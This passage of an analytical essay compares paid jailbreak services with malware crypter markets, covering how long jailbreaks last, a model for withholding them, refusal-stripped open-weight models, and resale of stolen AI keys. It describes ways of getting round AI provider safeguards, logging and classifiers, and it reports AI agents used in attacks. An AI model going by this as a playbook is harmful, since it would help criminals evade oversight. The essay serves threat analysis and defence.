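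The experiment also left out safety classifiers. A seller can download an open-weight model, but not the private classifier that checks requests to Fable 5. That classifier could still block a prompt that works on every open-weight stand-in, and the seller would have to send the prompt to Anthropic to find out. Stand-ins are therefore most useful against providers that rely mainly on the model's own refusals.

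### When nobody reads the logs

A provider benefits from its logs only if it examines them and acts. Trend Micro's servers were already receiving Scan4You's checks of web addresses when Trend Micro's analysts noticed them in the summer of 2012, while investigating a different group. Once the analysts understood the pattern, the company could block new domains within minutes or hours. It took five years to get the service closed, but Trend Micro could protect its customers before the arrests.

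SpaceXAI may have had a similar opportunity with Kriminal, whose requests to Grok all carried the same hidden instructions. Those instructions would have remained even if the requests had come through more accounts. But the company has announced no action, and its staff may never have looked for them.

Google acted against Xanthorox, but perhaps as late as 16 months after the service appeared. If Xanthorox used Gemini for most of that time, being able to see every request gave Google little advantage over an antivirus company that has to wait for a sample.

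A provider that learns of a jailbreak from an outside researcher can still search stored conversations for earlier uses, which may lead it to the seller's test accounts and to other customers. An antivirus company that captures a stub has no comparable record of the private scans that came before it. But the provider can search only as far back as it keeps data, which for Fable 5 is 30 days. If the seller finished testing two months before the first report, the provider would find only the traffic of paying customers.

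## Shared, exclusive and withheld products

Customers can expose a product by using it, even if the seller tested it in secret. A victim's antivirus product may send a copy of a packed file to the antivirus vendor, and a jailbreak wrapper sends every request to an AI provider. Sellers can reduce this exposure by accepting fewer customers. An attacker with no customers can also keep a jailbreak unused until a better model comes out.

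Sharing a stub among more customers can greatly shorten its life. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer has a 5% chance per day of exposing the stub. Its half-life is then about two weeks with one customer, under three days with five, and between six and seven hours with 50.

In this example, five customers who share a stub need about as many replacements in total as five customers with a stub each. But whenever one of the sharing customers exposes the stub, it stops working for all five. Private stubs may therefore cost more mainly because they fail less often for each customer. At the monthly prices in Recorded Future's survey, $2,500 for a shared stub and $6,000 for a private one, five sharing customers would bring in $12,500 a month and five private customers $30,000, for roughly the same number of new stubs.

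Real customers differ in how much they expose a stub, so a private stub also protects careful customers from careless ones.

### Private stubs and licence locks

Some crypter sellers also try to stop customers from sharing the product. According to BlackFog, ByteCrypter ties each licence to the hardware of one computer, so a copy will not run on another. This protects the seller's income and keeps people with unpaid copies from exposing the stub to detection. It doesn't limit how many victims a paying customer can target.

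Other sellers pack files by hand for customers who contact them on Telegram or Jabber, a messaging system. BlackFog considers this riskier than an established hosted service because the seller usually offers no refunds or guarantee of availability, and antivirus products are more likely to catch the file if nobody keeps repacking it. A customer may get a stub that few others use, but wait longer for a replacement when antivirus products start detecting it.

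### Whether a jailbreak can be exclusive

It is unclear whether any jailbreak seller offers an equivalent of the private stub. The closest known products are the €5,000 private installation of WormGPT and Xanthorox's $2,500 annual package, which included custom training. Either might have given the customer a separate service but not a separate jailbreak.

A wrapper has something like a licence lock, because customers never receive the jailbreak prompt and so cannot easily resell it. Lin and colleagues still recovered the prompts from nearly all the free chatbots they studied, though paid services may hide theirs better.

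The model's provider receives the jailbreak with the first request, even if the wrapper has only one customer. An antivirus company may not receive a private stub until the customer attacks someone whose computer reports the stub. Exclusivity should therefore extend a stub's life more than a jailbreak's.

Selling to a single customer could still help against a provider that seldom examines its logs, because one customer sends fewer requests and the seller has more control over what they ask. Xanthorox's developer tried to get some of the same benefit by banning customers who made phishing sites. A small customer base would help much less against a provider that checks every conversation.

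A seller could also give each customer a different jailbreak, as some crypter sellers generate a partly different stub for each buyer. This would work only if the provider's patches were narrow, because a classifier trained to block a whole class of jailbreaks could stop every customer's version after the provider saw one.

### Why people give jailbreaks away

Sellers also compete with people who publish jailbreaks for free. Some want to build a reputation, as Trim did with a free tutorial before launching a product. Academics have a similar incentive. Rando complains in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that jailbreak research is turning into a competition like ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, instead of improving researchers' understanding of AI security.

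Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X rather than accept the bounty programs' non-disclosure agreements. They also warn that researchers may publish to get attention, retaliate against a company or force it to act quickly.

Publishing a jailbreak makes it available to sellers, their potential customers and the provider. A seller is spared the work of finding it but has trouble charging for it, and the provider gets an example to train on. When a researcher instead reports a jailbreak privately through a bounty program, only the provider receives it. Better bounty programs could therefore hurt sellers who depend on public jailbreaks, even if researchers found no more jailbreaks than they do now.

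Some researchers want to publish fewer details about jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a standard test of AI models, recommends keeping exact prompts, reusable templates and automation code private. Developers would learn in general terms how their model failed, and trusted reviewers could check the evidence. This is meant to prevent misuse and stop developers from blocking the test's prompts without making the model more secure overall. If other researchers adopt this policy, sellers will have fewer jailbreaks to copy, but outsiders will also have fewer to study when measuring how long jailbreaks last.

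### A model of withheld jailbreaks

An attacker might keep a jailbreak secret because it could be worth more later. The online essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it for a more capable AI model. Crypter sellers don't have this reason to wait, because a stub does not become more valuable when antivirus companies release new products.

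The essay's model has two parameters. The first is the jailbreak's half-life, h. After a wait of w months, the chance that the jailbreak still works is 2^(−w/h). The second is the time it takes for AI capability to double, t. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the jailbreak's value, so a jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, compared with using the jailbreak immediately, is

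U(w) = 2^(−w/h) × (1 + w/t)

An attacker should keep waiting as long as the gain from a better model exceeds the risk of losing the jailbreak. The two balance when

w = h/ln 2 − t

Here h/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average lifetime, which is longer than its half-life because a few jailbreaks last a very long time. The best wait is the average lifetime minus one doubling time, t. Waiting helps only if h is greater than t × ln 2; otherwise, the attacker does better to use the jailbreak at once.

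The essay sets t to 4.3 months, an estimate from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human takes to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. That time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. With this value, the threshold for waiting is a half-life of about three months. The table applies the formulas to several half-lives.

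| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | The same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

If the jailbreak had a 12-month half-life, an attacker who waited would lose it more than half the time. Waiting would still be the better choice on average, because a jailbreak that survived would be worth about four times as much.

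Withheld jailbreaks make it hard to measure how long jailbreaks last, because researchers can test only those that people have published, reported or used where someone could see them. If attackers keep the best ones secret, those may last longer than the measurements suggest. It is also hard to tell whether attackers have reason to wait before using a jailbreak, since that depends on the half-life of unused jailbreaks, which researchers cannot observe.

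The essay adds that some skilled groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks because current models are not useful enough to them. Such groups would have no jailbreaks to withhold, but safeguards could still seem stronger than they are until these groups start looking.

### How far to trust the 13 months

The result does not depend much on the exact doubling time. METR's estimates range from 89 days for models since 2024 to about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. With a 12-month half-life, the best wait would be about 14 months at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A larger uncertainty is whether a model that can complete longer software tasks is worth proportionally more to a criminal.

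The assumption that value grows by equal steps matters much more. If the jailbreak's value doubled each time capability doubled, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would gain by waiting forever, which makes no practical sense. If value levelled off, the best wait would be shorter. According to the essay, the assumption could be wrong in either direction. Value might grow more slowly because a jailbroken model is valuable only for what attackers cannot already do with unrestricted models, which are also improving.

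The model also assumes that a jailbreak is equally likely to fail in any month. In practice, a new safeguard may break many jailbreaks at once, and it may arrive with the AI model the attacker is waiting for. Suppose an attacker's chances of keeping a jailbreak matched 0DIN's counts, at 70% for the move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and 12% for the move to Fable 5. To justify waiting, the first upgrade would have to make the jailbreak at least 1.4 times as valuable, and the second more than eight times as valuable.

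Davies reported that capability test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. An attacker would therefore do better to guess which provider will neglect its safeguards than to assume that every new model will be harder to break.

The attacker also needs to know whether a stored jailbreak still works, but each test on a hosted model reduces the secrecy the attacker is waiting to preserve. Without testing, the attacker may plan an operation around a jailbreak that stopped working months earlier.

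### How long secret software flaws last

The essay compares withheld jailbreaks to stockpiled zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws with no public fix. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 such flaws and the exploits, or attack programs, written for them between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after someone found the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

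These flaws lasted so long partly because other people seldom found them. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. However, flaws the owners bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average. This fits the idea that secrets don't last as long when more people know them, though the purchased flaws may also have been easier to find.

Other studies give less reason to expect flaws to have long lives. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that 12.7% of the flaws in their data had more than one discoverer. The figure for Android was 21.9%, based only on 2016 and 2017. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, estimated that flaws in IT infrastructure categories, the longest-lived they studied, lasted about three years on average. They started counting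 at the last major software update before discovery, so their estimates are not directly comparable with Ablon and Bogart's.

AI may have made all these figures out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved.

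Even when searching is faster, different searchers can find different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which three leading AI models searched the same software. Of the 121 potential flaws they found, 100 came from only one model and one came from all three. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares an AI system with a fuzzer, a program that looks for flaws by feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs. The two had 25% of their reported flaws in common, and dedicated experiments put the overlap at about 60%. A secret flaw could therefore remain undiscovered by others even after extensive searching.

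Jailbreaks probably don't last as long as software flaws, even when nobody else finds them. Ablon and Bogart describe flaws that developers unknowingly removed when they rewrote code, though attackers could still use them against older versions. AI providers replace or retrain their models and classifiers far more often than developers rewrite code, which can break jailbreaks the providers have never seen. They can also withdraw old versions.

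### Why most sellers would not wait

There is little public evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. The essay describes it as "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are, but gives no examples. A successful stockpile would leave little evidence, so the lack of it only slightly weakens the argument.

A more practical reason for sellers not to wait is that they need income now. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a similar choice for cyberattacks. It separates a method's chance of surviving if used from its chance of surviving if unused. Waiting makes sense when use is likely to expose the method, an unused method is likely to last, and a few rare opportunities are worth far more than the rest.

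In one of their examples, the payoff each year is the roll of a die, and using the method halves its chance of lasting another year. If an unused method has only a 10% chance of lasting, the attacker should use it whatever the roll. If it is certain to last, the attacker should wait for a four or higher. But if the payoff is always the same, as it roughly is for someone exploiting stolen card numbers, the attacker should use the method immediately and keep using it for as long as possible.

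A jailbreak seller with monthly subscribers is much more like the card thief. Under the essay's assumptions, a jailbreak should also have become about nine times as valuable between mid-2023 and mid-2026, but the prices of jailbreak services show little sign of such growth. The 2023 services charged about $65 to $199 a month, while Kriminal's paid plans cost $12.99 to $99 in 2026. Free jailbreaks and competing sellers may have kept prices down while customers got more for their money, but in that case the seller would gain little by waiting.

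A jailbreak seller who finds two working prompts might still use one and save the other until a patch arrives. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, a study based on two million attack signatures, found similar restraint among criminals who attack large numbers of people. They choose easy targets, update their tools slowly, and avoid deploying a new attack until they expect it to earn more than the old one. Some of the most expensive crypter packages already include a second stub. A spare prompt would shorten customers' interruptions, but the seller would hold it only until the next patch, which could come long before the 13 months in the essay's example.

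Government spies and other well-funded groups have more reason to save a jailbreak for later, since one important target can matter more to them than years of routine use. But they may be able to find another when they need it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that individual jailbreaks become less effective as companies update their models, while the underlying weakness remains. A group that expects to find a new jailbreak within a few days gains little by storing one for a year, though it would have more reason to do so for a model as hard to break as Fable 5.

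## Products that a provider's patch does not reach

Someone can sell forbidden answers without a working jailbreak. They can run an open-weight model with its refusals removed, which no AI company can patch. They can also resell stolen access to commercial models, which leaves the safeguards in place but makes someone else pay for the answers.

A modified model goes out of date over months, as better models appear, while a stolen key can stop working the day it is stolen.

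### Open-weight models that no longer refuse

Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, but some people remove the refusals and publish the altered models. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing refusals once took time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. ThreatDown counted 6,644.

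Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a broader definition and found more than 11,000 such models. They traced which models and datasets people had used to build them. The total includes merged and compressed versions of other models, so criminals have far fewer distinct models to choose from. One model had over 19 million installs. They also found hundreds of malicious applications built on these models, including some for writing malicious code.

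Altering a model to remove its refusals does not remove all of them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 collections of model files from Hugging Face and tested some of the altered models. On average, the original models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests and the altered ones with 80%. A customer may therefore still be refused, but can try again without risking a ban.

The provider of a hosted model can make it stricter overnight, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. If Hugging Face deletes a modified model, people who downloaded it can keep running their copies and sharing them elsewhere. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the next model's training data, but that does not change the models already in circulation.

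### Luciferus

Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* examines Luciferus, a subscription service that a seller advertised on the criminal forum Exploit on 24 August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller had joined the forum in April and claimed to run a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify the claim and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

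Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan. According to Markovic, it replied in Russian with an explanation and source code. The researchers did not run the code, so the test confirms that Luciferus answers requests for malware but not that the malware works.

The forum advert and the service's own website list different names and prices for the three standard plans:

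| Plan | Monthly price on the forum | Monthly price on the website | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $35 | $22 | 37% |
| Middle | $55 | $34.75 | 37% |
| Most expensive | $75 | $47.14 | 37% |

Sophos had no explanation for the price difference. It is almost exactly the same for each plan, which suggests that the seller offered both groups the same product and either charged forum customers a mark-up or gave website customers a discount.

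The forum advert also offered a private model, trained on the buyer's data and run on dedicated hardware, at a price that depended on the buyer's needs. This resembles a crypter seller's private stub, but no AI provider is trying to block Luciferus, so the buyer mainly gains privacy and a model better suited to the task.

Sophos considers Luciferus more stable than a jailbreak of a mainstream model. The 2023 survey of malicious AI services provides little support for that view. FreedomGPT, which ran on an uncensored open-weight model, was still available in March 2024, but so were three services that relied on jailbreaks.

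A seller like this still has to rent servers and collect payments, and police could seize the website. Luciferus' customers also have to trust the seller with their requests, as AVCheck's customers did before the police obtained its database. But after a takedown, the seller could put the same model on another server without finding a new jailbreak.

The seller also faces competition. Lin, Li and colleagues found criminals on underground forums sharing methods and scripts for building cheap alternatives to the paid services. Customers can also download a modified model if they have a computer that can run it. A service such as Luciferus mainly saves them the trouble. Its cheapest forum plan costs almost the same as the $34.99 plan from Kriminal, which has to pay for access to commercial models.

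### What a jailbreak seller can still offer

Jailbreak sellers can charge for what the best closed models do better than the best open ones. By mid-2026, that difference was small for many hacking tasks. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. The evaluators compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was about two months older, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six weeks older. Kimi performed "competitively on structured cyber security tasks" but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

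By December 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimated the lag on cybersecurity tasks at five to 13 months. If that is right, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles about every 131 days, as METR estimated, the best closed models could handle tasks roughly two to eight times as long as the best open-weight models can. METR measured mostly software work, so the advantage in an attack could be larger or smaller.

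A jailbreak seller may not be able to deliver all of that advantage. Fable 5 costs far more to jailbreak than Grok, so a small seller will probably choose a model that is easier to break. The customer is then choosing between Grok and an open-weight model, and a good open-weight model may be nearly as capable. Jailbreaking can also make a model worse at multi-step work, as Zhu and colleagues found with a version of Opus 4.6.

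Many customers don't need the best model. An older open-weight model can write a phishing email, and someone who sends thousands of them probably cares more about price and reliability than about recent improvements. The customers with the most reason to pay for a jailbreak want help with difficult work, such as finding an unknown vulnerability, and providers have put some of their strongest safeguards on such requests.

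A seller who uses a modified model eventually has to replace it, because customers will notice that competitors' models are better. But the seller can choose when to do this and can keep the old model running until the new one is ready. The replacement may require only a free download, since other people publish modified versions of new models. A jailbreak seller cannot control when a patch arrives and may learn of it from customers' complaints.

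### Stolen access becomes a business

LLMjacking began as a way to use AI at someone else's expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term and published the first documented cases in 2024. Attackers stole cloud credentials from compromised systems and checked which AI services the credentials gave access to. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

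Later that year, CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reported that Sysdig had seen a tenfold increase in requests by July. Most prompts were for role-playing, so many early users of stolen access probably wanted entertainment rather than hacking, although some role-play breaks providers' rules.

By early 2026, researchers had documented an organised supply chain. Pillar Security, which researches attacks on AI systems, set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated unprotected AI servers, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026. Some came from a group whose activity the company named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three linked participants, including one who searched the internet for exposed servers and others who checked that the access worked and sold it.

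Techzine attributes all 35,000 sessions to this operation, but Pillar Security attributes them to several attackers and also describes a separate campaign. The total measures how often criminals probed the decoy, but Bizarre Bazaar's share of it is unclear. The decoy also cannot show how many customers the operation had.

Criminals sell stolen access in other forms too. In Sophos' *AI in the underground*, one forum seller offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another advertised access to several models as a way to save money. Both sellers were new, but other forum users quickly endorsed them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found sellers openly advertising stolen session tokens, which let a criminal use an account as if its owner had already logged in. A buyer can test a key with one request, so selling one is easier than convincing buyers of "jailbroken" access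 that the jailbreak works.

### Jet Night

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that its incident response team, Mandiant, investigated that year. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims included banks and other financial companies, retailers, and technology and transport companies on three continents, and that some received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

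*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes criminals who often began with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. One group collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested each by requesting a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. The victim's security tools did not detect this. In several cases, the attackers switched on an AI service that the victim had never used and so had little reason to check for charges.

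Other criminals run what Google calls "LLM mixers", which pool stolen keys and resell the access. A mixer sends each customer's request through one of the keys, tracks usage and hides where the request came from. One mixer, Jet Night, sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month that it says includes the leading models. Google believes it runs on stolen keys. In one incident, a criminal used stolen access to make more than 500,000 requests for the service in under eight hours.

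Jet Night's price only makes sense if the seller does not pay for the answers. A single day's charges of $100,000 equal a month's fees from about 1,700 subscribers. Kriminal, which has to pay its suppliers, limits the number of messages even on its most expensive plan. A low price for unlimited use is a sign that the access may be stolen, though a seller could also run a cheap open-weight model and lie about it.

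When a victim or provider revokes a stolen key, it stops working completely, whereas a patch for a jailbreak may miss reworded versions of the prompt. But the revocation affects only that key. A mixer with 50 others can send its customers' requests through them, and the customers may not notice. The seller therefore needs a steady supply of stolen keys, much as a crypter seller needs a steady supply of stubs.

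Jet Night has admitted outages on its public channel, and Google thinks they happen when victims notice that their keys have been stolen and revoke them, according to Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*. This is better evidence of an update cycle than anything published about paid jailbreaks, because it connects a defender's action to an interruption that customers experienced. But there are no figures for how often the outages happen or how long they last.

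Victims can be slow to revoke access, and charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone did. That would take ten days at $100,000 a day, although the criminals may have run up the charges faster. A mixer could reduce the risk of detection by using each key lightly, so that no victim sees a sudden increase. The incident with 500,000 requests suggests that its operators sometimes prefer to use a key as fast as they can before it stops working.

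Providers can shorten this stage without improving their safeguards against jailbreaks, either by limiting how much a new or inactive account may spend or by asking the owner before switching on an expensive service. Spending limits would also produce false positives, causing trouble for some legitimate customers, such as a company that suddenly needs far more access after launching a popular product. But a provider can resolve a question about unusual spending more easily than one about a user's intentions.

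### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Revoking stolen keys doesn't stop a seller from stealing more. In December 2024, Microsoft sued to stop one group of sellers, members of a network it calls Storm-2139. They had collected Microsoft customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts with access to AI services.

The network resold the access. Microsoft said that members also altered what the services could do and gave customers instructions for producing harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. Storm-2139 therefore sold stolen accounts and ways around the safeguards as one product.

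Microsoft divided the network's members into creators, who developed the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, and users. Crypter businesses separate development from sales in a similar way. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had already obtained a court order to seize a website the network depended on, and after the seizure some suspected members contacted Microsoft's lawyers to blame others.

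The lawsuit disrupted one network but evidently did not end the trade, since Bizarre Bazaar and Jet Night came later. Police action against crypter services had a similar result. But unlike revoking a key, a lawsuit can identify people and discourage them from starting again under the same name.

### Why stolen access still needs a jailbreak

A request sent with a stolen key goes to the same model as any other request. If someone uses Jet Night to ask Fable 5 for an exploit, Anthropic's classifiers should still block the request. Stolen access by itself saves the customer money and hides their identity. To get forbidden answers, the customer has to add a jailbreak or split the work into requests that look harmless.

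Better classifiers therefore reduce the value of stolen keys to people who want help with an attack, but not to those who just want cheap AI. A seller who adds a jailbreak depends on both the keys and the jailbreak. The victims can revoke the keys, and the provider can separately block the jailbreak.

The theft of a key can also make misuse easier to detect. A provider knows roughly how a retailer normally uses its account, so sudden questions about breaking into networks should stand out. The provider can then revoke the key and warn the retailer without closing the innocent customer's account. However, if the provider does not keep a customer's data, a criminal who steals that customer's key may get the same privacy.

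A criminal who stole credentials from one of the trusted organisations that use Mythos 5 might not need a jailbreak to get help that Fable 5 would refuse. There are no public reports of this happening, but the possibility gives providers a reason to protect these accounts more carefully than ordinary ones.

Serious attackers use stolen keys. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who used them to attack several victims. Anthropic says a campaign of this kind would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It says the same about criminals and a state spy in the report, so cheap access alone does not explain the attackers' improvement.

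### The British warning

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* concerns attackers who use agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security teams originally developed these frameworks to test their own organisations' defences. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

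The phrase covers both substitutes for a jailbreak but does not rank them. It also does not refer to paid jailbreak services, although some of the resellers may include a jailbreak. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) gives some evidence that open models are the more common choice. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI, said that older open models such as DeepSeek had worked well enough for many attackers.

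Loui also said that the safeguards on these models were easy to overcome, and that an attacker who met a refusal could start a new session and try again. Some attackers therefore use a simple jailbreak on an ordinary open-weight model instead of looking for a modified one. Nobody can patch the copy they are running, so a prompt that works on it will keep working, and they do not need a seller who promises updates.

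In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told the model to find a way in, with few further instructions. After 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a common type of flaw in the way a website handled its database. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new. Attackers who look for known weaknesses in thousands of organisations can succeed without the best model if each attempt is cheap.

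Agentic attacks also produce very many requests. On a commercial model, an attacker must pay for each one, and any of them might alert the provider. Running an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine avoids both problems. Stolen access to a commercial model avoids only the cost, so it is more attractive for tasks that an open model cannot do.

This evidence probably understates the use of jailbroken commercial models. The NCSC learns about attacks that victims notice, and it describes the recent ones as noisy and easy to detect. A careful group with a good jailbreak for a leading model would be less likely to appear in its figures. Companies such as Anthropic and Google, by contrast, can observe only the attackers who use their models. Most likely, open models are enough for most of the new automated attacks, while resold access and jailbreaks matter more for difficult ones.

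### Whether crypters have an equivalent

Crypter customers can also buy products that a new antivirus signature does not affect, such as stolen or fraudulently obtained signing certificates. FUD Crypt's operator had to keep replacing the accounts that supplied its digital signatures.

Selling code-signing certificates is very similar to LLMjacking. When the defender revokes the certificate or closes the account, the seller finds another. A classifier can still block a request made with a paying customer's stolen key, and antivirus products can likewise still recognise signed malware, so a criminal who buys a certificate usually needs a crypter as well.

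Other attackers avoid malware by logging in with stolen passwords and using legitimate programs, such as the remote-support software that a company's own technicians use. If an antivirus company added these programs to its database, it would block them for everyone who needs them. This is closer to the case of an open-weight model, since the attacker has nothing to repackage. But the victim can still block the program on its own network or notice that someone is using it at an unusual hour.

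AI may provide another substitute. Analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which makes it harder to track malware by family. A program written for one victim has no existing signature, so its author may not need a crypter to hide it. If open-weight models make such programs cheap enough, crypter sellers and jailbreak sellers could both lose customers.

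New malware still has to run on the victim's protected computer, where behaviour detection may catch it. But the customer of an uncensored AI service can choose a model without safeguards, because a phishing email or a piece of code is equally useful whichever model wrote it.
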